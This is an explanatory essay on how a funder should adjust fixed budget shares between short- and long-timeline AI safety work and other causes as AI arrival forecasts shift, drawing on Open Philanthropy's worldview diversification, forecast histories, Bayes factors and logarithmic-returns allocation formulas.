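# Updating fixed budget shares as AI timeline evidence arrives

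## Fixed shares, AI timelines and the choice a funder faces

A foundation that works on several unrelated problems can estimate how much good a dollar would do in each area and send the next dollar wherever the estimate is highest. Or it can divide the budget in advance, with one part for each broad outlook on what matters or what the future holds, and let the staff in charge of each part find the best grants by that outlook's standards. Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation now called Coefficient Giving, developed a version of the divided budget between 2016 and 2018 to handle disagreements about ethics and about how far to trust speculative reasoning. Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive don't fit this scheme well because they keep changing. Many moved earlier after the capability jumps of 2022, and a division based on the old forecasts may no longer make sense.

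Suppose a funder has 100 million dollars a year (all figures here are illustrative). It puts 20 million into AI safety work that has to produce results soon, and 80 million into pandemic preparedness, nuclear risk and slow institution-building, which do most of their good if the world has decades to use them. It chose this split when it thought there was a 20% chance of transformative AI within ten years. After seeing new evidence, it now thinks the chance is 50%, and it has to decide whether to change the shares.

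If the funder kept matching shares to probabilities, it would split its budget 50/50. The AI safety staff would have two and a half times their old budget, and everyone else would lose 30 million of their 80 million. But matching was only ever a rough convenience. The right split also depends on how much good extra money does in each area, what is lost when a programme shrinks, and whether the new 50% estimate is credible.

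### The terms

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and later ran it, defined "transformative AI" in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which some defined level of AI arrives, and "short timelines" put a lot of probability on near dates. Two forecasters can agree on the median date and still disagree about the next ten years, which is the period the funder's split depends on. A credence is the probability that a person or organisation assigns to a claim. If a funder puts most of its probability on dates twenty years away, its credence that AI will reach the defined level within ten years will rise as time passes, even without new evidence.

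The starting figure of 20% is invented, but it is fairly close to what real funders have believed. Open Philanthropy said in 2016 that it saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Ajeya Cotra (2021), then a senior research analyst there, gave a roughly 10% chance in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, that the computing power to train such a system would become affordable within ten years.

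*Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) uses "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. These beliefs can concern facts, morals or method, and usually combine all three. A bucket is a part of the budget that a funder reserves for one worldview and spends by that worldview's standard. A fixed share is the percentage of the budget that goes to a bucket, and it stays the same between reviews even if new evidence arrives. In the example, the short-timeline bucket funds work that is useful if transformative AI arrives within ten years, and the long-timeline bucket funds work that is useful if it does not. Real grants don't always divide this neatly (a vaccine platform can be useful in either case), but the simplification makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

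The alternative to a fixed share is continuous expected-value updating, in which the funder resets the whole allocation to maximise expected value each time its credences change. The target share is the share this method recommends at the funder's current credences. In the practical version described by Nuño Sempere (2023) in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, the funder estimates the relative value of projects in different areas and tries to equalise the value of the last dollar spent across areas and across years. Sempere favoured this approach but conceded that nobody can yet do it properly. He judged estimation to be fairly advanced in global health, nascent in animal welfare and very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future, which includes AI safety.

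Updating in this way need not mean putting everything into one area. Karnofsky guessed in 2016 that in causes like farm animal welfare or AI risk, past a certain level of funding, ten times the money would accomplish only about twice as much. If one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others, putting ten units of money into the best one would yield 10 units of good (twice five), while putting one unit into each would yield 14 (five plus nine). Karnofsky added that this holds only where the worldviews are reasonably close in expected value. If one of them supports grants that are orders of magnitude better, diminishing returns are not enough to justify funding the rest.

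### Why Open Philanthropy wanted buckets

Karnofsky published a fuller case for buckets in January 2018. It came out of a review of how to choose between causes, which *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* describes as a major focus of Open Philanthropy's work in 2017. He mainly had in mind a long-termist worldview, which judges grants by their effect on the long-run future of civilisation, and two near-termist ones, one that gives real moral weight to animals and one that gives them none. He had four reasons for not comparing everything on one scale.

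Some of these views have no common unit. Suppose a funder gives 10% credence to the view that a chicken's life counts for 1% as much as a human's, and 90% to the view that it counts for nothing. With human lives as the unit, a chicken gets an expected weight of 0.1%. Campaigns against battery cages help hens so cheaply that even this small weight would send a great deal of money to animals. If a chicken's life is the unit instead, a human life is worth 100 on the animal-inclusive view and some astronomical number on the other. Even a modest credence in the human-centred view then dominates the sum, and the money goes to people. The same credences therefore lead to opposite recommendations, depending on the unit. Karnofsky found human lives the more intuitive unit, but he could not name a clear principle for choosing it.

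He also worried that an expected-value calculation could beg the question. One reason people reject the long-termist view is that they distrust large conclusions drawn from speculative estimates. Weighing their objection as one more speculative estimate in the calculation assumes they are wrong.

Breadth also had practical benefits. A foundation with staff in many causes can help many kinds of donors, apply lessons from one field to another, and expand quickly in a field that turns out to matter more than it had thought. Karnofsky feared that using a single scale would lead Open Philanthropy to concentrate almost everything in one area, and that if that area were long-termism, nobody could observe the results for decades.

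Karnofsky called his last reason the outlier opportunities principle. He imagined a funder who estimates that cage-free campaigns do as much good per dollar as improving five years of human life, while the best global health charities need 500 dollars to improve one. The funder then gets a chance to improve two million years for one million dollars. This is a thousand times better than the usual human-centred grant, but still less than half as good as more cage-free work when both are measured on a single scale. A strict maximiser would turn it down, but Karnofsky thought there was a strong intuitive case for taking it.

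These reasons support spreading money across worldviews, but they are much weaker support for fixing the proportions. Karnofsky said explicitly in 2016 that diversification did not commit him to any particular division. In 2018 he expected the split to emerge from repeated rounds of tentative guesses, and he wanted more money to go to worldviews that had unusually good opportunities at the time. A funder that keeps a 20/80 split however the evidence changes is following a stricter rule than the one he defended.

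### Whether a timeline is the kind of thing that gets a bucket

By the definition above, a belief about AI timelines could be a worldview. Worldviews can include beliefs about facts, and "transformative AI will probably arrive within ten years" is debatable and favours a certain kind of giving. How a funder should treat a worldview matters more, and Karnofsky left that open in 2018. He saw two ways to model worldviews. They might be like agents with fundamentally different goals who have to share a budget and can bargain over it, or like competing empirical beliefs, which the funder handles by assigning probabilities and comparing expected value.

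The two models have different implications when new evidence arrives. Agents with different goals have claims on the money that do not depend on who is right about the facts. Karnofsky argues from a "veil of ignorance" that people with different values, not yet knowing which of them would become rich, would agree that whoever did should fund everyone's most important causes up to the point of diminishing returns. A new forecast is not grounds for abandoning such an agreement unless its terms allow it. A belief has no comparable claim, so if the funder comes to think it less likely to be true, the reason for spending money on it weakens to the same degree.

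Timelines look much more like beliefs. The funder in the example wants both buckets to lower the chance of catastrophe and is unsure only about when the work must be finished, so the problem with units does not arise. In 2021, Cotra was already trying to estimate how much existential risk the "last long-termist dollar" would remove, a measure that can cover both AI safety and pandemic work. When the funder's credence in a short timeline rises from 20% to 50%, the odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1. If nothing else has changed, the expected value of a dollar spent on short-timeline work quadruples relative to one spent on long-timeline work, whatever the unit.

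Each new generation of AI systems also adds evidence about when transformative AI might arrive, and once the ten years are up, everyone will know whether it arrived in that time. No experiment due next year will settle how much a chicken's life is worth. Karnofsky drew a roughly similar distinction. He thought the moral weight of animals was a candidate for separate buckets, but he recommended ordinary expected-value reasoning to someone who discounted animals purely because of factual doubts that they are conscious. By that standard, a disagreement about dates should also be handled with expected-value reasoning.

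The distinction between empirical and moral disagreements is less clear in practice. Cotra sorted disagreements about timelines by what would resolve them. Sometimes one person knows more about a parameter, such as the future of computer hardware, and the other adopts the better estimate. Sometimes one has built a more detailed model of something the other had only guessed at. But in her experience, most of the large and persistent disagreements come from different intuitions about how much weight debatable considerations deserve, and these can be bound up with dozens of other differences in outlook. She expected changing anyone's mind about them to be slow. So two well-informed people can watch the same AI systems appear for years and still disagree widely, much as people do about moral questions. A funder with both of them on its staff may reasonably feel that they hold different worldviews.

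This gives some support to holding a reserve for the view a funder finds less likely. It gives much less support to a share that never moves, since even people with stubborn intuitions shift somewhat, and a funder can average their credences and act on the average. Distrust of forecasts is also a weak reason to keep the share fixed. Cotra pointed out that general humility about prediction has two opposing effects. It suggests spreading probability widely, which puts more of it on the very near future, but it also suggests suspicion of anyone who announces that something extraordinary is about to happen. A commenter proposed that the two together should leave somewhat more weight on later dates, and she thought that was fair. Even then, the funder ends up with a different credence and so a different target share, which may or may not be 20%.

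Some people doubt that timelines matter so much. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster whose own median was then about 2032, suggested to Cotra that persuading everyone to move their median from 2050 to 2032 might change little, because people choose what to work on mainly by tractability, neglectedness and personal fit. Cotra accepted that this could be true of many individual careers, but said that a difference of that size would affect Open Philanthropy's priorities, and that it was running projects that might convince it of much shorter timelines.

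Yet Open Philanthropy had no separate buckets for AI timelines. A participant in the 2021 session asked whether it divided its money further within its three main areas, for instance between short and long AI timelines. Cotra replied on 1 February 2021 that it had no "firmly-articulated" divisions beyond the three worldviews of 2018. Within a worldview, it could use judgement to adjust how much each grant received, based on differences such as how quickly results would come back or how great the risk of self-delusion was. The funder in the worked example gives a fixed share to a factual belief, which Open Philanthropy, the foundation that made buckets well known, had not done as of that date.

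### Moving the shares, restoring them, and spending faster

Investors use the word "rebalancing" to mean nearly the opposite of what this funder is considering. FINRA's *Asset Allocation*, a guide for investors from the body that oversees American brokers, describes rebalancing as regular adjustment to make sure a portfolio still hits its target. Some investments grow faster than others, so the mix drifts and the investor trades back to the original proportions. If the AI safety staff found only 15 million dollars' worth of good grants one year and their colleagues spent the other 85 million, returning to 20/80 the next year would be rebalancing in this sense. For a funder whose forecast has changed, rebalancing means replacing 20/80 with a new target. Restoring the old mix would preserve the gap that the new evidence opened between the funder's spending and that new target.

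Shorter timelines also raise the question of how fast to spend, which is easy to confuse with how to divide the spending. If the funder kept its shares at 20/80 but doubled its total to 200 million a year, the short-timeline bucket would get 40 million, the same as it would from a 40/60 split of the old 100 million. But the long-timeline bucket would get 160 million instead of 60 million, and the endowment would run down much sooner.

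Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan for conventional poverty relief shows how a funder can fix a cause's share of capital without fixing how fast the money is spent. It tentatively set aside 10% of its available capital. Half of that was to go out as a constant 5% of each year's grants. The other half had a fixed purpose but no timetable, and the charity evaluator GiveWell could choose to spend it over anywhere from five years to fifty or more. GiveWell chose a pace near the fast end, which did not change the share of capital.

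In 2021, Cotra was asked what she would do with an extra 10 billion dollars. She said there were not 10 billion dollars' worth of opportunities she would be excited to fund at the time, and she expected more and better ones in the medium term, so it made sense to save the marginal dollar. This judgement about how fast to spend also depends on a timeline, since money saved for better opportunities is of little use for AI safety if transformative AI arrives before anyone spends it. The worked example holds the total budget at 100 million dollars a year, so every extra dollar for the short-timeline bucket must come from the long-timeline one.

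## Measuring how far the forecasts have moved

Several groups publish forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. They define advanced AI differently, ask different people and word their questions differently, so a funder has to choose which forecasts to follow before it can measure how far they have moved.

Metaculus, a website that combines probability estimates from the public, has two long-running questions about general AI. The easier is now called *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). An older version of the page, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, required a single system that could pass a Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to be taken for a person), score 90% on a test of common-sense language, do well on the maths section of the SAT and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. According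 to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), adds a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose the machine, expert knowledge in many fields, and enough robotic skill to assemble a car from instructions.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish AI research. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a standing panel. The panel considered a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical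 occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their past median forecasts.

The table gives the date by which each source put the chance of arrival at 50%, with the date of the forecast in brackets.

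| Source and event | Up to spring 2022 | Later in 2022 | 2023 to early 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | October 2042 (about March 2022) | 2028 (October) | January 2026 (after GPT-4) | April 2027 (August) | August 2028 (July) |
| Metaculus, general AI | mid-2057 (about March 2022) | 2040 (October) | October 2031 (after GPT-4) | July 2032 (August) | – |
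| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | – | 2059 or 2060, depending on rounding | 2047 (2023 survey) | – | 2042 (published in September) |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, AGI | – | – | – | – | 2050, if it comes before 2100 (April–May) |
| Kokotajlo, AI that matches top experts | 2029 (August 2021) | 2027 (December) | 2027 (November 2023) | 2028 (April), 2030 (November) | December 2030 (January), about mid-2029 (April) |
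| Lifland, AI that matches top experts | 2060 (2021) | 2050 (July) | 2038 (January 2024) | 2031 (April), 2035 (November) | January 2035 (January), about mid-2033 (April) |

### What moved, and when

Between 2016 and 2021 some forecasts hardly changed, while others moved by more than a decade. In 2021 Karnofsky still gave "more than a 10% chance" of transformative AI by 2036, in line with Open Philanthropy's figure from 2016. Kokotajlo's median went from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in November 2020. On Metaculus, the median for weakly general AI fell from about 2050 in early 2020 to 2032 by that autumn, then rose to 2047 a year later.

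In April 2022, after several labs had published strong new models, including Google's language model PaLM, the same median fell to 2033. By the end of October it was 2028. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later and GPT-4 the following March. The Decoder then reported a median of January 2026. Most of the drop from 2042 came before ChatGPT's release. The median for the harder question also fell by about 17 years before the release and by another 8 or 9 after it.

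Many forecasts moved later again in 2025. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 at the start of the year to 2030 in November, when he wrote that things were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. The post *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks named forecasters, so a change in who responds can't affect its results. Only one of them expected AGI sooner at the end of 2025 than at the beginning, but all of those who revised their forecasts between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

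Kokotajlo and Lifland were among them. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concerns an earlier milestone, the "automated coder", the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, and their dates for expert-level AI moved about a year and a half earlier. An August 2026 update from AI Futures Project shortened the forecasts slightly more. But Metaculus's date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later between August 2025 and July 2026. A funder following Metaculus's headline date would have moved money out of its short-timeline bucket, while one following Kokotajlo would have begun moving money in by April.

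### From a median to a probability

The funder's budget depends on the probability that transformative AI arrives by a certain date. A median forecast gives that probability only if the median falls on that date. To measure how forecasts have changed, the funder should choose an event and a deadline and keep both fixed. If it set its shares in January 2022 with a ten-year horizon, the deadline stays at the end of 2031. When it plans new grants, it will also need the probability for the next ten years, which it should track separately.

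No source in the table forecasts exactly the funder's event, and forecasts of similar events can differ widely. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 50% chance that every occupation could be fully automated by 2116. AI Impacts defines the two events in nearly the same terms, except that the first concerns tasks and the second occupations. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says it isn't clear why occupations should take so much longer, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks.

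Another question answered by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is closer to transformative AI. Experts rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is an example of level 8 and agriculture of level 9. They gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which makes a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2040 if level 9 or above is roughly what Karnofsky meant by "transformative". The same panel gave an 80% chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a 25% chance that this would happen by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about 20%, which is approximate because the figures are medians of separate answers. So the panel's figure for about the same date is 20% or 35%, depending on the event, and the funder has to decide which event its short-timeline grants are meant for.

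If a source gives quartiles as well as a median, the funder can interpolate to estimate the probability of general AI by its deadline. In August 2025, the Metaculus forecast was a 25% chance of general AI by November 2027, 50% by July 2032 and 75% by December 2041. A deadline at the end of 2035 falls three and a half years into the nine and a half years between the last two dates, so spreading the 25 percentage points evenly over that period gives about 59%. A curve that rises faster at first would add a few points, but the choice of source matters much more.

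The panel's AGI answers imply a probability below 20% by the end of 2035. The 2023 AI Impacts survey implies about 30%, since 80,000 Hours puts the survey's 25% date in the early 2030s. If the funder in the example moved its deadline to the end of 2035 and matched budget shares to probabilities, the short-timeline bucket would get under 20 million dollars on the panel's forecast, about 30 million on the survey's and almost 60 million on Metaculus's. These forecasts come from different years and concern different events. Formal models add more disagreement. A review by Epoch AI, a research institute, found medians from 2052 in one model to after 2100 in another.

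### When a later date is not bad news for short timelines

A median can move later just because time has passed. If the event has not happened by some date s, the probability that a forecaster had placed before s has to go somewhere else. Write F(t) for the old probability of arrival by date t. With no other news, the new one is

(F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s)).

On 31 August 2025, Metaculus gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. Interpolating between these dates gives about a 36% chance of arrival before 26 July 2026. If the forecasters had learned nothing in those eleven months except that no such system had appeared, their new median would have been the date at which the old curve reached 68%, around the middle of 2029. That 68% is the 36% ruled out plus half of the remaining 64%.

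Metaculus's actual median on 26 July 2026 was 23 August 2028, which was 16 months later than the old one but most of a year earlier than the passage of time alone would have made it. On this arithmetic, the forecasters had received some news in favour of short timelines even though their median moved later. This reading assumes that the old quartiles were everyone's considered beliefs. Some of the probability placed before 2026 may have come from old entries that nobody had revised, in which case the passage of time explains less of the change. The funder can't tell from the two medians alone which way the evidence pointed.

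The quartiles can also move in opposite directions. An undated copy of Metaculus's question list, whose forecaster count places it after August 2025, has a median of 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and a 75% date of 1 November 2029. Compared with August 2025, the median is more than four months later and the 75% date seven months earlier. The chance of arrival by the end of 2029 rose from about 72% to a little over 75%. Because the copy is undated, we can't tell whether it came before or after the July 2026 reading. That is a good reason for a funder to save its own dated record of the whole distribution at each review.

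Extending the trend in median forecasts works badly. Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, noted the fall after GPT-4, and the post included a chart with a straight line through the medians for general AI. The medians had been falling by 5.5 years per calendar year, and on that line the forecast date would match the current date in October 2025. A reader who used only the predictions from 2022 onwards got 31 October 2023. Both dates passed with the question still open. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* found no consistent direction in forecasters' errors across 16 questions, with progress faster than predicted on eight and slower on eight.

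### Whether it is still the same forecast

Metaculus's easier question used to have "Artificial General Intelligence" in its title and now has "weakly general AI", so anyone comparing an AGI headline from 2022 with today's general AI question would be comparing two different events. The old page listed its bar as arguably somewhat lower than that of a related question. In a change that is easier to miss, AI Futures Project announced in August 2026 that its forecasts now assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowing it down. The group admitted that it had not been clear about this before and that some of its members had already been assuming it. A funder wants the chance that transformative AI will actually arrive by the funder's deadline, so it should lower these forecasts to account for any delay it expects from politics or developers'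 caution.

The group of forecasters also changes. The easier Metaculus question had about 20 forecasters at the start and 747 by the time of The Decoder's report. In the month around the April 2022 drop, the number rose from 284 to 354, and some of the newcomers presumably came because of the news about AI. Metaculus gives recent predictions more weight, so on a question with 300 forecasters, fewer than 20 new entries could shift the community figure substantially. Part of the drop may therefore reflect who joined that month, though the newcomers may also have been right.

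Comparisons within a fixed group avoid this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute identified 264 experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on short-range questions) who answered its question about AI's impact in both summer 2025 and spring 2026. The experts' average expectation rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on the ten-level scale, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups moved modestly towards expecting greater impact, during a period when several well-known forecasters had pushed their AGI dates back.

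Samotsvety (2023), a team of successful forecasters, also had nearly the same members in two successive exercises. It gave a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042 in the first and, according to 80,000 Hours, about 28% by 2030 in the second. Samotsvety warned that members who find AI important may have been more willing to take part, and keeping the same members does not remove that selection effect. In a separate 2022 exercise, 33 superforecasters did not reach 25% until about 2048, on what 80,000 Hours describes as the same definition.

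Forecasts from one site can seem inconsistent even at a single moment. One undated copy of Metaculus's page forecasts weakly general AI in October 2027 and superintelligent AI 42 months later, in spring 2031. The same page forecasts general AI in July 2032, more than a year after superintelligence. Different people answer each question, and medians don't have to be exactly consistent, so a funder should not use them to build a detailed sequence of events.

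A forecast can also change because someone found a mistake. Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, and he attributes this partly to corrections to the model behind *AI 2027*. From those corrections, the funder can conclude that the earlier date deserved less weight than it had seemed to, but not that AI progress slowed that summer.

### Counting the same news once

If Kokotajlo, Lifland and Metaculus all move their forecasts earlier in the same month, the funder has fewer than three independent reasons to move, because the forecasters read the same results and each other's work. Kokotajlo said he lengthened his timeline in February 2025 mainly because of an argument that Lifland and a colleague had been developing. Lifland said he shortened his in mid-2024 at least partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines. He was also one of Samotsvety's leaders,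 according to 80,000 Hours. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* says that seeing other people's updates gave its author a reason to update, so a funder who treats that author's forecast as independent support for those forecasters is counting them twice.

The same problem can arise within a single forecast. The April 2026 update listed four reasons for moving the coding milestone earlier. Three concern the research organisation METR's "time horizon" measurements, which estimate the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete. METR had revised its test suite, new models had done well on it, and the forecasters had shortened their estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5 months. The fourth is that Claude Opus 4.6, one of those new models, had impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the time horizon he thought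 an automated coder would need. The four reasons overlap, so a funder that had already adjusted its forecast for METR's results should not have adjusted again by the full amount when the update came out.

By August the group had three ways of estimating when the automated coder would arrive, based on time horizons, on how much AI speeds up programmers, and on AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as some reason for more confidence, and it is, since revenue and time horizons are quite different measurements. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three independent estimates, because he chose the inputs to all three himself, partly in deference to colleagues. The group also acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming its existing views.

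To avoid counting the same evidence twice, the funder can list the underlying events, such as a benchmark result or a new measurement of programmers' speed, and ask what each adds to the others. It can use forecasters to help interpret an event without counting each revised date as another event.

### How strong the evidence has to be

The Bayes factor measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. Here it is the probability of seeing the evidence if transformative AI will arrive by the deadline, divided by the probability of seeing the same evidence if transformative AI will not arrive by then. Multiplying the old odds by this factor gives the new odds.

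Moving from 20% to 50% quadruples the funder's odds on a short timeline, so the evidence has to be four times as likely with short timelines as with long ones. If a run of results as strong as that of 2022 had an 80% chance of appearing with short timelines, it must have had only a 20% chance with long ones. A funder who thinks the chance with long timelines was 50% can at most double its odds, because no probability is greater than one. Its credence then can't go above one third.

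Lifland's forecasts give one measure of how surprising the 2022 results were. In 2021 he put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at a little over 10%. By July 2022 he had raised it to about 20%, because he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks, MATH (a set of competition problems) and MMLU (a broad exam across academic subjects). His odds rose from roughly 1 to 9 to 1 to 4, a factor of about 2.25, or slightly less because he started above 10%. The same factor would raise the funder's 20% to 36%. This update is a good deal smaller than the one in the worked example, even though Lifland was paying close attention and admitted he had been badly wrong.

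There are reasons to use a smaller factor than his. One reader of Leong's post thought the Metaculus median for general AI had turned around in December 2021, before PaLM and the other models people usually cite. If so, those models can't have started the fall, though another reader replied that the data were too noisy to date the turn to a month. The first reader also thought AI research in 2021 had matched what people already expected if they believed in scaling, the idea that larger models trained on more data keep improving. A funder who had accepted that idea but still thought transformative AI was decades away for other reasons should have been less surprised by the 2022 models and should move less.

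The Bayes factor also depends on what someone thinks benchmarks measure. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that a person can have long timelines and still expect scores to climb quickly, if they think the scores are weak evidence of progress towards human-level AI. For that person, a high score on MATH is about equally likely whether timelines are short or long, so the Bayes factor is close to one. Lifland took the benchmarks more seriously, so it was reasonable for him to update further on the same result.

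A larger factor could also be justified. Lifland's number covers the results up to July 2022, and a funder reviewing its shares in mid-2023 would also have seen ChatGPT and GPT-4. A second piece of evidence with a factor of 2.25 would take the funder from 36% to about 56%, but the factor has to be 2.25 for someone who already knows the first piece. ChatGPT surprised the public, but much of it was familiar to specialists who had followed the earlier models. GPT-4 is more plausibly new evidence, though by then improvement in language models was no longer surprising in itself.

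On this record, 50% is hard to justify from the 2022 results alone. A figure in the mid-thirties is easier to defend, and the funder would need later evidence, without double-counting, to reach 50%. The same arithmetic applies when forecasts lengthen. To go from 50% back to 20%, the funder would need evidence that is four times as likely if timelines are long as if they are short. If the median forecast moves one year later over the course of a year, that may provide no such evidence.

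## Working out the share that a new forecast implies

The funder in the example moved from a 20/80 split to 50/50 by matching shares to probabilities. This rule gives the best split if money has a particular kind of diminishing return and the stakes are the same whether AI comes early or late. If either condition fails, the best split can be very different from the probabilities.

### The formula

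Let p be the funder's credence that transformative AI will arrive within ten years, B its yearly budget, and s the share of B in the short-timeline bucket. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of a bucket's money adds the same amount of good, so going from 10 to 20 million dollars helps as much as going from 40 to 80 million. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, gave this as Open Philanthropy's default where it lacks clear data. Write a for the stakes if transformative AI arrives within the ten years and b for the stakes if it doesn't, and assume for now that each bucket does good only in its own case. The expected value of a split is then

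V(s) = p·a·ln(sB) + (1 − p)·b·ln((1 − s)B)

An extra dollar adds pa/(sB) in the short-timeline bucket and (1 − p)b/((1 − s)B) in the long-timeline one. If one of these is larger, the funder gains by moving a dollar there, so at the best split they are equal. Solving for s gives the target share:

s* = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The target share doesn't depend on the size of the budget. If a equals b, it doesn't depend on the stakes either and equals p, which is why matching works in that case. The table shows the target share for other stakes. The middle column uses 36%, the credence this funder would have after an update as large as Lifland's in 2022.

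| Stakes, short to long | Credence 20% | Credence 36% | Credence 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 8% | 16% | 25% |
| 1 to 1 | 20% | 36% | 50% |
| 3 to 1 | 43% | 63% | 75% |

A funder who thinks three times as much is at stake in the short case should have been at 43% before any news arrived, so for that funder the original 20/80 split was already wrong. Written as odds, the formula is

s*/(1 − s*) = p/(1 − p) × a/b

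so a fourfold change in the ratio of stakes moves the target exactly as far as a fourfold change in the odds on a short timeline.

The answer is very different if returns are linear, meaning that the hundredth million in a bucket does as much good as the first. The value of a split is then proportional to pa·s + (1 − p)b·(1 − s). This is a straight line in s, so the best split is at one end, with all the money in one bucket. With equal stakes, the funder should put everything into the long-timeline bucket when p is below 50% and everything into the short-timeline bucket when it is above. With stakes of 3 to 1, the switch comes at 25%. Each time the forecast crossed the switching point, the funder would have to move the whole 100 million.

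Karnofsky's 2016 guess that ten times the money accomplishes about twice as much lies between the two. It implies that the good done grows roughly as the 0.3 power of the money, so the best split raises the odds in the formula above to the power 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43. With equal stakes, the target is 12% at a credence of 20% and 50% at a credence of 50%. Logarithmic returns are therefore a fairly cautious assumption. If returns diminish more slowly than that, the funder should give a larger share to the likelier case.

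### What standing still costs

Suppose the stakes are equal, the target has moved to p, and the funder keeps its old share s. Subtracting V(s) from V(p) gives the loss:

cost = p ln(p/s) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − s))

This expression is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is easier to interpret as lost budget. Multiplying the whole budget by k adds ln k to V, so a loss of c in V is as bad as shrinking the budget to e^(−c) of its size.

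For s = 20% and p = 50%, the cost is ½ ln 2.5 + ½ ln 0.625, which is about 0.223, and e^(−0.223) is 0.80. Holding 20% when the target is 50% is therefore as bad as losing 20% of the budget. The funder would do equally well with 80 million dollars split 40/40 as with 100 million split 20/80. If the target had moved only to 25%, the gap would be a sixth as wide. Holding 20% would then cost 0.25 ln 1.25 + 0.75 ln 0.9375, or about 0.7% of the budget, which is less than a twentieth as much.

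A small gap between the actual share and the target loses little, because at the target the last dollar does equal good in both buckets. With 20 million in the short-timeline bucket and 80 million in the other, the next dollar does a third more good in the short-timeline bucket if the credence is 25%, and four times as much if it is 50%. Each additional misplaced dollar adds to the loss. For modest gaps, the loss is close to (p − s)²/(2p(1 − p)), where p is the credence and s is the actual share, so it grows with the square of the gap.

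The formula also gives the cost of overreacting. If the evidence supports a 36% share, staying at 20% costs about 6.6% of the budget a year and jumping to 50% costs about 3.9%. If a funder moves to 50% and the forecast then falls back to 20%, staying at 50% costs about 17.5% a year. These figures exclude the cost of moving the money.

With unequal stakes, the formula still works if the target share replaces p. A funder that gives the short case a credence of 50% and thinks it has three times the stakes has a target share of 75%. If the funder still spends 20% of its budget on that case, it loses about half the value of the budget. But logarithmic returns exaggerate the harm of extreme splits, because under them an empty bucket is infinitely bad. Real fields usually have other donors, so one funder's absence doesn't leave them with nothing.

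### Whether a shorter timeline favours AI work

This calculation holds the stakes fixed while the forecast changes. But some of the news that shortens a timeline also changes how much good the funder can do if the short timeline is right. The ratio a/b would have to fall to a quarter of its old value for the target to stay at 20% while the credence rises to 50%.

It could fall because research needs time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, advises decision-makers to take the shift towards shorter timelines seriously, but warns that many of the preparations it recommends may not mature in time on the shortest credible timelines. As an extreme case, suppose that all 30 points of new probability fall on the next two years, and that nothing the funder pays for can be ready by then. The short-timeline bucket is still useful only in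 the original 20% of cases. But the long-timeline bucket is now useful in 50% of cases instead of 80%, so with equal stakes the target share still rises from 20% to 20/(20 + 50), or about 29%.

How much it weakens that case depends on how long the work takes. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), Toby Ord puts the chance of transformative AI in the next five years at about 1 in 5, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines, because people's best option is often several times better than their second best. Ord thinks the world as a whole should hedge more against early AI, but that people already working on AI risk may have gone too far and neglected slow projects. His argument for slow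 projects is weaker under the funder's new forecast than under its old one, because a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years leaves a ten-year project with only half its value.

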